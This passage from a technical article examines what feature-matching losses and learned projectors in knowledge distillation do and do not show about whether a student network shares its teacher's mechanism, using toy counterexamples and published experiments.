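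Zero loss also means little when there are few inputs. If the student's feature vectors for those inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as inputs, some projector will map them exactly onto any teacher's features. An untrained student with 768 features could therefore match a teacher perfectly on 500 images. This hardly matters with millions of training images, but it does matter when someone refits a projector on a few hundred examples to see how similar two networks are.

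### A student narrower than its teacher

Each column of $SW$ is a weighted sum of the student's $d_s$ feature columns, so $SW$ has rank at most $d_s$. A narrow student can therefore predict at most $d_s$ independent directions of the teacher's features, however long it trains.

The best choice of directions follows from a standard result, the Eckart–Young theorem. Centre the teacher's features and find their principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the features vary along them. Call the variances $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$. Of all matrices with rank $d_s$, the one closest to $T$ keeps the first $d_s$ components and drops the others, so

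$$\min_{S,\,W}\ \frac{1}{n}\lVert T - SW\rVert_F^2 \;=\; \sum_{j=d_s+1}^{d_t} \lambda_j$$

The lowest possible loss is the teacher's variance outside its leading $d_s$ principal components. If the projector has no constant term, as in TinyBERT, the components and variance are computed without subtracting the mean. The loss can reach zero only if the teacher's features vary along at most $d_s$ directions.

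In the toy example, the teacher's four hidden units hold the subtotal twice and the third number twice. With independent inputs of variance 1, the subtotal has a variance of 2 and the third number 1. Because each is held twice, the principal components have variances of 4, 2, 0 and 0. A student with two hidden units can therefore reach zero loss. With one hidden unit, the lowest possible loss is 2, which the student reaches by holding the subtotal and dropping the third number.

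But a one-unit student that holds the subtotal can't add up the three numbers. To give the right output, the student has to hold the total instead, and its matching loss is then about 2.67. So the student with the lower matching loss gets the task wrong. If an engineer trained a student on both losses at once, the result would depend on how the engineer weighted them.

### The same features by a different route

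Width isn't the only problem. In the next example the student matches its teacher perfectly, and they compute different things.

The teacher receives three bits and computes $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two bits is 1. It holds the answer in one unit and outputs it. The student also has one unit at the matched layer, but it copies $x_3$. In the training data, $x_3$ always equals $x_1$ XOR $x_2$:

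| Input | In the training data? | Teacher's feature and output | Student's feature and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1) | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | No | 1 | 0 |

The two features are identical on the four training inputs, and the matching and output losses are both 0 and CKA is 1. But the networks give different outputs on (0, 1, 0), which is not a training input.

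Swapping activations at the matched layer wouldn't reveal the difference. If a researcher overwrites the unit with a 1, both networks output 1, because both pass the unit's value straight to the output. The two networks share a mechanism from this layer onwards but differ in how they compute the unit's value. To see that difference, the researcher has to change the inputs or intervene on an earlier layer.

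There are 256 Boolean functions of three bits, and 16 of them fit these four examples. One remedy is more data. If the training set contained all eight inputs, the student that copies $x_3$ would have a positive loss, and only the teacher's function would fit.

Even then, the student could compute that function differently. Let ReLU be the common operation that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The teacher might compute XOR as

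$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

and the student as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$

The two networks agree on every input. The teacher counts the ones and corrects for the case where there are two. The student checks separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". If we ablate the second ReLU unit in each network, the teacher gives the wrong output when both bits are 1, and the student gives the wrong output when only the second bit is 1. The errors don't match under any other pairing of the units either.

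A second matching loss on the ReLU units would distinguish this student from the teacher, because no linear projector can turn the student's two units into the teacher's correction term, which is 1 only when both bits are 1. Matching at more depths therefore rules out some alternative ways of computing the answer, as Aguilar and colleagues supposed.

### The same features, unused

The other kind of failure comes after the matched layer. Suppose the teacher's hidden layer has one unit, $a$, and the teacher outputs the value of $a$. The student's hidden layer has two units, $(a, b)$, and $b$ equals $a$ on all the data. The projector uses $a$, and the student's output layer uses $b$. All the losses are zero. If we remove $a$ from both networks, the teacher's output changes and the student's doesn't.

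This case is like student B, which held the subtotal without using it, but it is harder to detect. B's extra unit changed the similarities between inputs, so B's CKA with the teacher was about 0.91. Here the extra unit duplicates the first, which doubles every entry in the student's similarity table. CKA ignores overall scale, so the score is exactly 1.

If $a$ and $b$ really are the same thing, one can fairly object that the researcher removed the wrong unit. The projector could equally well have read $b$, or half of each, and weight decay (the usual small penalty on large weights) would favour the even split. With that split, removing everything the projector reads would remove both copies, and the student's output would change just as the teacher's does. The objection no longer holds if the student computes $a$ as $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, like the teacher, but gets $b$ by copying $x_3$. On the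 input (0, 1, 0), the student then has the right answer in $a$ but outputs the wrong one from $b$.

Braun and colleagues used features of this kind to change a network's hidden layers without changing what it does. In any network, one can add a hidden unit with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, or duplicate a unit and halve both copies' outgoing weights. They also trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units to classify handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its hidden activations on 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. Its predicted label for each training image did not change.

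Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the elephants, and part of their theory suggests why. For two-layer linear networks, they derived the expected error when small random noise disturbs the weights. With suitably scaled noise, this error depends on the total squared size of the hidden activations plus that of the output weights. An unused hidden unit adds to the activation total without helping with the task, so training that favors tolerance to weight noise, or small activations and weights, should remove it. Favoring tolerance to input noise or good performance on new data doesn't have this effect.

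A student lowers its matching loss by copying the teacher's features, even those its later layers don't use. So the usual reason to expect few unused features in a network is weaker for matched students. That reason may become stronger again late in training for recipes like FitNets and TinyBERT, which drop the matching loss before the end.

### When a linear difference does no harm

None of this makes the projector itself suspicious. A student can store its features in a different linear form and still compute just as its teacher does, because the next layer can absorb the difference. For a two-layer linear network and any invertible matrix $Q$,

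$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)x$$

The left network has hidden features $h$, while the right network has $Qh$ and output weights that undo $Q$. If we overwrite $h$ with $h'$ in the left network and $Qh$ with $Qh'$ in the right, both outputs become $W_2h'$. The two networks respond identically to every such intervention, so they share a mechanism, with $Q$ mapping the left network's features to the right's. A loss like DistilBERT's cosine loss would penalise the difference between $h$ and $Qh$, even though that difference doesn't affect the mechanism.

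This defence has two limits. First, the second network's output weights have to contain $Q^{-1}$, and a small matching loss doesn't guarantee this. Student B has good features but the wrong output weights. Second, the algebra works only where the next operation is linear. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so if the units are reordered or scaled by positive numbers before it, the change can be undone afterwards, but a rotation generally can't.

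Braun and colleagues also tested whether linear predictivity identifies networks that compute the same function. They randomly changed the weights of linear networks while keeping the output fixed, and measured how well one hidden layer linearly predicted another. Their score, $R^2$, is the share of variance explained, so a matching loss divided by the teacher's variance is $1 - R^2$. Pairs with the same function scored only slightly higher on average than pairs with different functions. The score depended most on whether the predicting network's hidden layer also carried information irrelevant to its task, which allowed it to predict almost anything.

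Linear networks exaggerate the effect, because all their features are linear in the input and a hidden layer that keeps the whole input can predict every one of them. In a deep image classifier, the teacher's later features are far from linear in the pixels, so a student has to do non-linear computation to predict them. But that computation can still differ from the teacher's, as the two XOR circuits show.

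Similarity scores can also miss a shared mechanism. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that a broad class of changes that preserve a network's function can affect its features only by adding, duplicating or scaling them. Duplication alone can change CKA substantially. A student could have one unit for the subtotal and nine identical units for the third number, each with a ninth of the usual output weight. It would use both quantities as the toy teacher does, and swapping the subtotal would have the same effect in both networks. Yet its CKA with the teacher would be about 0.63, lower than the 0.75 of student A, which doesn't hold the subtotal. A linear projector can undo the duplication by reading only one of the nine copies.

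### What a non-linear projector would prove

A small loss with a linear projector proves only that the teacher's features can be linearly decoded from the student's, and a small loss with a more flexible projector proves less. Suppose the teacher's feature is $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, and the student's hidden layer just copies $x_1$ and $x_2$. No linear projector can predict the XOR from these copies. The best one always outputs ½, for a loss of ¼. A projector with its own layer of ReLUs can compute XOR exactly and bring the loss to zero, but then the teacher's computation happens in the projector, which is discarded after training.

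If the projector can be any function, zero loss requires only that the student's features differ whenever the teacher's do. Untrained networks often meet this condition. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives every input a different hidden state.

The main theorem in that paper goes further and concerns interventions. It says that for any algorithm that solves a task and any network that solves it, one can find a reversible recoding of the network's layers under which the network appears to carry out the algorithm. If a researcher swaps the recoded value of one of the algorithm's variables for its value on another input, the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would. There are five assumptions:

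- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer keeps all inputs distinct, so no information about the input is lost.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to give one to each variable in the algorithm and leave a spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

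The proof builds the recoding one layer at a time. There are only countably many inputs, so they produce only countably many hidden states, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. The proof can therefore recode the layer so that each new coordinate identifies the entire hidden state on its own. Each coordinate then determines every variable in the algorithm, so the proof can assign variables to coordinates freely.

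When a researcher replaces one coordinate with its value on another input, the result is usually a combination that no real input produces. The recoding is still undefined there, so the proof is free to map each such combination to a hidden state from which the network happens to give the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such states exist, and there are enough of them to give each combination a different one.

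The recoding works like an enormous lookup table that contains the answer to every possible swap. For it to exist, the network's later layers only need to be able to produce each answer somehow. The theorem doesn't cover some of the toy networks. Student A, for example, breaks the second assumption because it gives the same hidden state for (2, 3, 4) and (1, 1, 7).

A proof that a recoding exists doesn't mean that anyone could find it, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* tests whether one can be found for language models from the Pythia family. The task is to complete sentences about Mary and John, and the algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible learned recoding, models with random weights gave the algorithm's answer after 100% of swaps, although they couldn't do the task. A linear recoding came close to perfect only for the fully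 trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's own performance during training. When the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences, the flexible recoding failed too, which suggests that it had partly memorised the answers.

If we treat the teacher in feature matching as the algorithm, the theorem implies that a student that gives the same answers as the teacher will pass any test of shared mechanism, as long as the tester can use an arbitrary recoding and the student has room for all the teacher's variables. A narrow student doesn't have a unit for each of the teacher's, so the result covers only a coarser description of what the teacher does. Even so, a low loss through a deep, flexible projector is poor evidence of a shared mechanism, especially on the training inputs. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the computation real projectors take over.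 A linear projector avoids this problem, but a student that copies $x_3$ or leaves a feature unused still passes with one.

### The case from hard tasks

All these counterexamples involve easy tasks or spare capacity. The XOR student can succeed by copying a bit because four examples don't fully determine the function, and student B can hold an unused subtotal because it has a third unit. If the task is hard and the student has no spare units, there might be only one way to compute the answer.

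Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn this intuition into theorems. They mainly want to explain why artificial networks trained on hard tasks come to resemble animal brains, but the mathematics applies to any two networks. They compare features just before the non-linearity and distinguish two kinds of agreement. In weak alignment, an injective affine map (a linear map plus a constant, which never sends two different points to the same place) turns one network's features into the other's. In strong alignment, each unit in one network is a rescaled copy of a unit in the other.

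In their first theorem, weak alignment at two adjacent layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one, for all the units that the task uses. A ReLU unit counts as used if its value before the ReLU crosses zero as the network's inputs vary and the next layer gives it some weight. At the crossing, the unit's output changes from flat to sloping, which puts a bend in the next layer's features. An injective affine map can't remove this bend, so the other network's features must bend there too. They can do so only if that network has a unit that crosses zero at the same inputs. Two linear functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other, so the units match.

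Adding a ReLU after the hidden layer of the toy example separates the students, provided the inputs can be negative as well as positive. If the subtotal is 3 and the third number is −2, the teacher's hidden values go from (3, 3, −2, −2) to (3, 3, 0, 0) and its output is 3. Students B, C and D all have hidden values (3, −2, 1), which become (3, 0, 1), but their outputs are 1, 2 and 3. In the original example, no loss could distinguish these students. Now the output loss rules out B and C, and only D, which shares the teacher's mechanism, has zero loss on both terms. With only positive inputs, the ReLUs never switch off and all the students match again, so the result depends on the range of the data as well as the architecture.

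A second set of theorems shows that if two networks' last layers agree up to an injective affine map, and every layer is minimal, then their units correspond in every earlier layer too. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering, because the correspondence is proved one layer at a time, from the last layer back. Minimal means, roughly, that no unit is unused or redundant, and that each unit produces a bend or curve in the output that no other unit in the layer could account for. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, so randomly picked weights would have zero probability of being one.

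Zippering is the best theoretical argument that matched students compute like their teachers, but it requires agreement only at the last layer, which output distillation already aims for. If two networks met all of its conditions, matching their hidden layers would be unnecessary. Matching them could still help in practice by making a good solution easier to find or by keeping errors from building up between layers.

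Those errors can be a serious problem. For networks that agree only approximately, Yamins and Nayebi limit how many units at layer $r$ can lack a counterpart. As a share of the layer, it is

$$\text{unmatched share} \le \frac{1}{d_r}\left(\frac{G\,e_s}{1-\theta}\right)^2, \qquad G = L_r L_{r+1}\cdots L_{s-1}$$

Here $e_s$ is the mismatch at the last layer $s$, each $L$ limits how much a mismatch can grow in one step back, $\theta$ is how closely two units must agree to count, and $d_r$ is the number of units. Suppose the mismatch could double at each of five steps, the layer has 768 units, and the required score is 0.9 out of 1. Then $G$ is 32, and the bound gives a guarantee only if $e_s^2$ is below 0.0075. Yamins and Nayebi haven't worked out the constants for real architectures, so nobody knows whether the true figures are better or worse.

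### Whether distilled students meet the conditions

Distilled students usually fall well short of the condition that they agree with their teacher at the last layer. DistilBERT scored well below its teacher on language tasks, and the best-known FitNets student was more accurate than its teacher. We can't convert these gaps directly into a value for $e_s$, but they rule out exact agreement.

The proofs also assume agreement over a continuous region of activations, because detecting a bend requires nearby points on both sides of it. A training set is a finite sample. The proofs don't rule out the student that copies $x_3$, because four isolated points can't reveal a bend. A large and varied dataset comes closer to covering a continuous region, but for language models, whose inputs are strings of separate symbols, such a region is always an idealisation. The proof in *The Non-Linear Representation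 Dilemma* makes the opposite assumption, that the inputs are countable, which is partly why the two papers can reach such different conclusions about the same kind of network.

The first theorem requires matching two layers that are adjacent in both networks, which few recipes do. FitNets matches only one layer, and TinyBERT matches adjacent student layers to teacher layers that are three apart. Yamins and Nayebi allow networks of different depths if one can pair up their single-layer steps, and they also prove a looser version in which a unit's counterpart may be spread over several nearby layers.

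The point in the layer where features are compared also matters. Yamins and Nayebi reproduce a result on image classifiers trained from different random starting weights. A linear map predicts one network's features from another's quite well before each non-linearity, but much worse after it. The theorems use features from before the non-linearity, and if independently trained networks already match well there, a low matching loss is less impressive.

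Both networks must also be minimal. Compression pushes the student toward minimality, because a small network has little room for redundant units. But distillation works because a smaller network can do nearly as well as the teacher, so the task doesn't force the teacher to use all its units. The first theorem guarantees a match for at least $m/d$ of a layer's $d$ units, where $m$ is the smallest number of used units with which a network of that design can reach a given loss. If a student with the teacher's depth and half its width reaches the loss, then $m$ is at most half the teacher's width. The guarantee could still cover every unit in the student, but at most half of the teacher's.

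Yamins and Nayebi expect $m/d$ to be moderate or high in real networks. They argue that because larger language models keep improving, the extra capacity must be useful. They propose measuring $m/d$ by pruning units or by retraining with narrower layers, and distillation is close to the retraining experiment. A student that matches its teacher's loss at a fifth of the width would be evidence that the teacher is much wider than it needs to be. A student with a much higher loss would not show that the teacher needs its width, because the student might only have trained badly.

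If two minimal networks agree exactly at one layer, the theorems imply that they have the same number of units in the layer before. So a student with fewer units in a layer than a minimal teacher can only approximate the teacher's next layer, and what a small matching loss proves then depends on the unknown constants.

The measure-zero exceptions may also occur in practice, because training doesn't pick weights at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should tend towards these exceptions, but they leave the question open. Distillation might make one kind of exception, a non-minimal network, more likely, since a matching loss can favour features that the student never uses.

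DistilBERT and TinyBERT match hidden states in the transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each attention and feed-forward block adds its result. Yamins and Nayebi find that weak alignment can spread back through the residual stream from the last layer, but that the stream's individual coordinates need not correspond even when it does. Units and attention heads inside the blocks can correspond, so a researcher who wants to know whether two language models share a mechanism has to compare those, however well the hidden states match.

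## What the learned projection does during training

The mathematics so far treats the projector as the best possible map between two finished networks. In practice, the projector starts with random weights and learns alongside the student, so changes to either can lower the matching loss. Changes to the student make its features more like the teacher's, but any improvement that comes from the projector is lost when the engineer discards it.

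### How a linear projector stores correlations

Miles and Mikolajczyk (2024), in *Understanding the Role of the Projector in Knowledge Distillation*, work out how a linear projector changes during training. With $S$, $T$ and $W$ as before, but for a single batch of images, the gradient of the loss $\tfrac12\lVert SW - T\rVert_F^2$ with respect to $W$ is $S^\top(SW - T)$. Gradient descent moves $W$ the opposite way, so each step changes it in proportion to

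$$\dot W = S^\top T - S^\top S\,W = C_{st} - C_s W$$

The table $C_{st}$ has a row for each student feature and a column for each teacher feature. An entry is large when the two features tend to be high on the same images. $C_s$ is the same kind of table for pairs of student features. The first term strengthens the weight between student and teacher features that occur together, and the second corrects for overlap among the student's features. $W$ stops changing when $C_s W = C_{st}$, which is the normal equation for linear regression.

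In the toy example, students B, C and D each have hidden units for the subtotal, the third number and the total. With independent inputs of variance 1, the covariances of these units with the teacher's subtotal are 2, 0 and 2. If the projector starts at zero, its first step gives equal weight to the student's subtotal and total, because their covariances with the teacher's subtotal are equal. If the student stays fixed, the weights settle at ⅔, −⅓ and ⅓. These weights recover the subtotal exactly, so hidden values of 5, 4 and 9 give 5. They use all three units, although the first alone is enough.

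B, C and D all get this same projector, since neither table involves the weights after the hidden layer. The projector takes input from D's third unit, which D never uses. The projector's weights follow correlations and are a poor guide to which units the student relies on, even though the projector was the obvious place to look for which parts of the two networks correspond.

If the student's features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $C_s$ can be scaled to the identity matrix, and a step with learning rate $\alpha$ becomes

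$$W \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,W + \alpha\, C_{st}$$

This is a moving average of the correlations in past batches. Miles and Mikolajczyk get something similar for ordinary features by setting the weight decay equal to the learning rate, though engineers normally use far weaker decay.

The stored correlations affect the student's training because the matching loss reaches the student only through the projector. The loss pushes the student's features in the direction $(T - SW)W^\top$, the error on the current batch converted to the student's dimensions by a matrix that reflects earlier batches. Miles and Mikolajczyk argue that this removes the need for the similarity tables or memory buffers that some older methods use. That may be true for accuracy, but a projector can still undo a stretch in the student's features that the relational losses would penalise.

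### Directions that the projector drops

The same expression shows how a projector can keep the student from learning part of the teacher's features. Any matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular directions and another rotation, and the stretch factors are its singular values. When a singular value is close to zero, the projector almost removes the corresponding direction in the student's features, and the matching loss hardly trains the student along it.

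Miles and Mikolajczyk tracked the projection's singular values while a ResNet-18 learned from a ResNet-50 (image classifiers with 18 and 50 layers). They compared unnormalised features with L2 normalisation, which scales each image's feature vector to length 1, and batch normalisation, which gives each feature a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the batch. Far fewer singular values shrank towards zero under the schemes that produced better students.

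They measured the effect on accuracy with other pairs of networks, using a fifth of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. A small MobileNetV2 scored 50.89% without a teacher, 52.91% with L2 normalisation and 56.09% with batch normalisation. For an EfficientNet student the figures were 64.48%, 64.23% and 67.95%, so the teacher did not help with L2 normalisation.

This is only a correlation across a few schemes, but it has a plausible explanation. In the earlier example, the teacher stored its whole answer in a unit with a variance of 0.0003, so a student could fail to match that unit with almost no increase in its loss. Batch normalisation of the teacher's features would give the unit about as much weight in the loss as any other. Normalisation wouldn't help if the important quantity were a low-variance combination of several high-variance units.

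Miles and Mikolajczyk found that the correlation between a projector's inputs and outputs fell during training for every design they tested, and fell further for larger projectors. They conclude that a large projector can learn features that the student's own layers lack, as in the case where the projector computed XOR and the student only copied the bits. They used a linear projector for their large-scale experiments, but one with a hidden layer of 1,024 units on CIFAR-100.

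### Projectors between layers of equal width

Training students with and without a projector between layers of the same width can show whether the projector does more than convert widths. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) made this comparison at the last layer before the classifier in *Understanding the Effects of Projectors in Knowledge Distillation*. They trained the students on the correct labels plus a cosine loss like DistilBERT's. Their projector was a single layer of weights followed by a ReLU, and they removed the projector after training. They also tried averaging the outputs of three projectors with different random starting weights.

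| Student and teacher | No teacher | No projector | One projector | Three projectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8 from VGG13, CIFAR-100 | 70.74 | 73.76 | 73.84 | 74.35 |
| ResNet8x4 from ResNet32x4, CIFAR-100 | 72.93 | 73.66 | 75.14 | 76.08 |
| ResNet18 from ResNet34, ImageNet | 69.75 | 71.63 | 71.67 | 71.94 |

The figures are accuracies in per cent. A single projector made a clear difference in only one of the three pairs, but three projectors helped in all of them.

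Chen, Wang and colleagues explain that the projector helps by letting the student's features differ from the teacher's. Without a projector, the same features have to both match the teacher's and separate the classes. When the researchers gave the matching loss more weight in that setup, the student's accuracy on its own training images fell. With a projector, accuracy rose on both training and test images.

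The three projectors also specialise. In one run, the features from one projector came closest to the teacher's on beavers and otters, while those from another came closest on clocks and lobsters. The ReLU matters here because an average of linear projectors is itself a linear projector. Without the ReLU, the ResNet8x4 student's accuracy fell from 76.08% to 75.04%. The specialisation makes it harder to use the projector to match parts of the student to parts of the teacher, because each projector implies a different correspondence.

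Deepening the projector from one layer to four lowered the same student's accuracy from 75.14% to 74.30%. Chen, Wang and colleagues suspect that a deep projector overfits the teacher's features.

### How much of the matching the projector does

In their most revealing experiment, Chen, Wang and colleagues added a projector to output distillation, which doesn't normally need one because teacher and student both have one logit per class. They put the projector, a 100 × 100 matrix, between the student's logits and the distillation loss, and still computed the label loss directly from the student's logits. They then split the remaining mismatch with the teacher into two parts. The target-class loss compares the probabilities that the networks give to the correct class, and the non-target loss compares how they divide the rest among the wrong classes.

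| Loss on training images | Trained without projector | Trained with projector, before projection | Trained with projector, after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | 0.971 | 4.341 | 0.825 |
| Non-target classes | 1.093 | 1.014 | 1.005 |

After the projection, this student matches the teacher better than the ordinary student does on both the correct class and the wrong classes. Before the projection, its loss on the correct class is more than four times the ordinary student's. Most of the match on the correct class therefore comes from the projector and is lost when the engineer removes it. The projection changes almost nothing on the wrong classes, where the student's own logits are already slightly closer to the teacher's than the ordinary student's are. A low matching loss at the end of training can therefore hide a large mismatch on the correct class, even when the student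 does resemble the teacher on the wrong ones.

For features, the same paper reports a result that seems to support the opposite conclusion. Chen, Wang and colleagues computed CKA between the teacher's features and the student's features before projection, on CIFAR-100 training images. They used a version of CKA that compares distances between images instead of dot products. In both pairs of networks they tested, the student trained with a projector had higher CKA than the one trained without, and using three projectors raised it further. They plot these scores during training but give no values, so it is hard to say how much the projector raises CKA.

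Their earlier paper, *Improved Feature Distillation via Projector Ensemble* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), used cosine similarity to compare the two ResNet students with the teacher, feature by feature. The student trained without a projector was clearly closer to the teacher, although its features separated the classes less well.

The cosine and CKA results can both be right. Suppose a teacher represents every cat as (10, 1) and every dog as (10, −1), while a student represents indoor photographs as (10, 1) and outdoor ones as (10, −1). If half the cats and half the dogs are indoors, the student's CKA with the teacher is 0. Its average cosine is still 0.99, because every vector has the same large first coordinate. The rotated student from the earlier three-example batch has a cosine of only 0.6 but a CKA of 1. A projector allows a student like the rotated one, which keeps its own coordinates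 and still arranges the images as the teacher does.

The logit result is also consistent with this. It concerns how much probability the student gives to the correct class, which CKA at the preceding layer doesn't measure.

It is less clear whether the higher CKA reflects anything the students inherited from the teacher, since good classifiers tend to resemble one another anyway. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured CKA on the training images, which the students with projectors also classified more accurately, so better classification alone could explain at least part of the increase. Ruling this out would require an independent student with similar training accuracy, or controls such as random teachers.

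### When the student cannot follow

A student narrower than its teacher often can't match all of the teacher's features. Miles and Mikolajczyk try to reduce this problem with a loss that raises each error to about the fourth or fifth power, adds the results and takes the logarithm. This concentrates training on the worst-matched features. With this change, the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-18 taught by a ResNet-50 rose from 70.03% to 71.29%.

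Tian, Xu and Li (2025), in *Distillation Dynamics*, argue that for vision transformers the mismatch can make matching counterproductive. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. They trained a small one, DeiT-Tiny, with a larger one, CaiT-S24, as the teacher:

| Training on the teacher's outputs, plus | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
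| Nothing else | 76.99 |
| First layer, learned projector | 76.86 |
| Last layer, learned projector | 76.72 |
| First layer, Fourier loss | 77.00 |
| Last layer, Fourier loss | 76.83 |
| First and last layers, Fourier loss | 77.08 |

The Fourier loss transforms each feature map into spatial frequencies before comparing the networks, and averages neighbouring channels to make the widths equal. Tian, Xu and Li see the agreement between two different methods as a sign that the late features themselves are the problem. But the methods are more alike than they look, because a Fourier transform leaves squared errors almost unchanged apart from a constant factor. The main difference is that only one learns how to convert the widths. Strikingly, the learned projector did no better than averaging neighbouring channels, even though the order of the channels is arbitrary.

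The gaps are small, and the paper reports only one accuracy figure for each setting. Halving the weight of the last-layer Fourier loss lowered accuracy from 76.83% to 76.48%, a larger drop than the one the paper sets out to explain. The authors take this as evidence that the teacher's late layers pull the student in the wrong direction, but it could also be noise. Noise is a less likely explanation for two other results. After 500 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300, the gap grew to 0.48 percentage points (78.07% against 77.59%), and with a different teacher, ViT-Large, last-layer matching again lowered accuracy, from 76.85% to 76.58%.

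The proposed explanation is that a large transformer's late layers spread information across all of their channels, which a student with fewer channels can't copy. Part of the evidence is a frequency spectrum computed along the list of channels. However, the order of the channels is arbitrary, so shuffling them and rearranging the weights to match would change the spectrum but not what the network computes.

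They also measured entropy, meaning how widely the activations at each location spread over the range of possible values. In the teacher, entropy falls over the first nine layers or so and then rises. A student trained only on the teacher's outputs developed the same U-shaped pattern. A student that also matched the first layer didn't, and the one that matched both the first and last layers had hardly any U. By this measure, matching individual layers made the student as a whole less like its teacher. However, the student that matched both layers was the most accurate, so the pattern can't be very important for the task.

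Feature matching does sometimes work with transformer students. Miles and Mikolajczyk trained the same DeiT-Tiny design with a convolutional network as the teacher, matching only the features just before the classifier. The student reached 77.2%, compared with 72.2% without a teacher and 74.5% for an earlier method with the same teacher and number of epochs. This is compatible with the explanation in *Distillation Dynamics* that convolutional networks' late features are more compact and easier to copy.

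In a larger student, DeiT-S, the matching seems to have affected layers that the loss didn't target. If we shift an image, the features in a convolutional layer shift with it, but those in an attention layer need not. Miles and Mikolajczyk shifted the input to a block of the student's attention layers and compared the output with a shifted copy of the original output. The squared difference was 1.52 in a student trained without distillation and 0.04 in their distilled student. This is some evidence that a student can pick up a general property of how its teacher computes. The evidence is limited because many different computations have this property, and the squared difference also falls if the activations get smaller.

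Cooper, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation*, attribute the poor results of feature matching to the output losses. They train the student's backbone (everything up to the last matched layer) only on the teacher's features. They train the later layers on the correct labels and don't use the teacher's outputs. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, this raised accuracy by up to 15% over standard methods.

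It works only if the engineer picks suitable teacher layers. The usual choice is the last layer of each stage of the network, but with those layers the student failed to converge in 6 of 12 cases. Cooper and colleagues instead choose layers by scoring each one on how well it separates the classes, how much variety it keeps within a class, and how large its activations are relative to the information they hold. In convolutional networks, the best layers are fairly late, where the network stops building up information about the image and starts to reduce it to a class. For one pair of networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, however, the usual layers did better than the ones chosen by score.

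In their transformer teacher, the score kept rising almost to the end, so they matched late layers, which *Distillation Dynamics* found harmful. Their student still improved, even though it had only 192 features per patch to the teacher's 768, so a shortage of channels can't fully explain the harm. Competition between the losses might, because Tian, Xu and Li trained the whole student on outputs and features together. The datasets were also much smaller than ImageNet, so the two studies can't be compared cleanly.

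Training the backbone only on features seems the most favourable case for inheriting the teacher's computation, since no other objective affects the backbone. But Cooper and colleagues evaluate the student by accuracy, which doesn't measure whether it computes in the same way as the teacher. The student also learns its own final layers, which can use the matched features differently from the teacher's.

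### Keeping the projector and the teacher's classifier

One way to stop the student from using the features differently from the teacher is to give it the teacher's own final layer. *Knowledge Distillation with the Reused Teacher Classifier* (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method called SimKD that does this. The finished network consists of the student's encoder (all its layers before the classifier), the projector and a copy of the teacher's classifier. The only loss is the squared difference between the projected features and the teacher's, so training needs no labels. A ResNet-8x4 trained this way scored 78.08% on CIFAR-100, compared with 74.42% for output distillation and 79.42% for the teacher.

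From the projector's output onwards, the finished network is identical to the teacher. If a researcher replaces the features at this point with the same new values in both networks, they produce the same output, so a student like B is impossible here. But the shared part is only one layer of weights, and the student can still compute the features differently from the teacher.

A stronger projector helps in this method. The ResNet-8x4 scored 75.15% with a single-layer projector and 78.08% with the standard three-layer one, while the matching loss on test images fell from 0.345 to 0.301. Chen, Wang and colleagues found the opposite with deeper projectors, but they discarded theirs after training. Both results make sense if a deep projector performs some of the computation the student would otherwise learn to do, because the network retains that computation only if it keeps the projector.

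Another experiment in the SimKD paper allows a more direct check. Chen, Mei and colleagues trained students as usual, froze their encoders and trained a new classifier on the features. In most of the network names below, the first number is the number of layers and the second relates to width.

| Student | Teacher | SimKD accuracy (%) | New classifier on frozen encoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-40-1 | WRN-40-2 | 75.56 | 74.48 |
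| ResNet-110 | ResNet-110x2 | 77.82 | 77.63 |
| ResNet-116 | ResNet-110x2 | 77.90 | 77.75 |
| ResNet-8x4 | ResNet-32x4 | 78.08 | 51.97 |
| ResNet-8x4 | WRN-40-2 | 76.75 | 45.03 |
| VGG-8 | ResNet-32x4 | 75.76 | 35.72 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | ResNet-32x4 | 78.39 | 21.56 |

These encoders may not separate the classes linearly, leaving the projector to do much of the separation. This explanation is likelier than Chen, Mei and colleagues' conclusion that a good classifier is hard to learn even from well-aligned features. Fitting one linear layer to fixed features is an easy optimisation problem with no bad local solutions, and changing the learning rate fifty-fold left the ResNet-8x4 result at about 52%. In the first three rows, where little is lost, the student has the teacher's basic design and about as many layers. In the other four, it is much shallower or has a different design. Seven pairs are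 too few to settle this, but the pattern suggests that a student without enough suitable layers of its own uses the projector's layers to compensate.

They also trained students on the matching and output losses together, and tested each one in two ways. With 60% of the weight on matching, the ResNet-8x4 scored 73.93% with its own classifier and 73.89% with the projector and the teacher's classifier. The answer could therefore be read from its encoder in two about equally accurate ways, and nothing in the training required both to use the same features.

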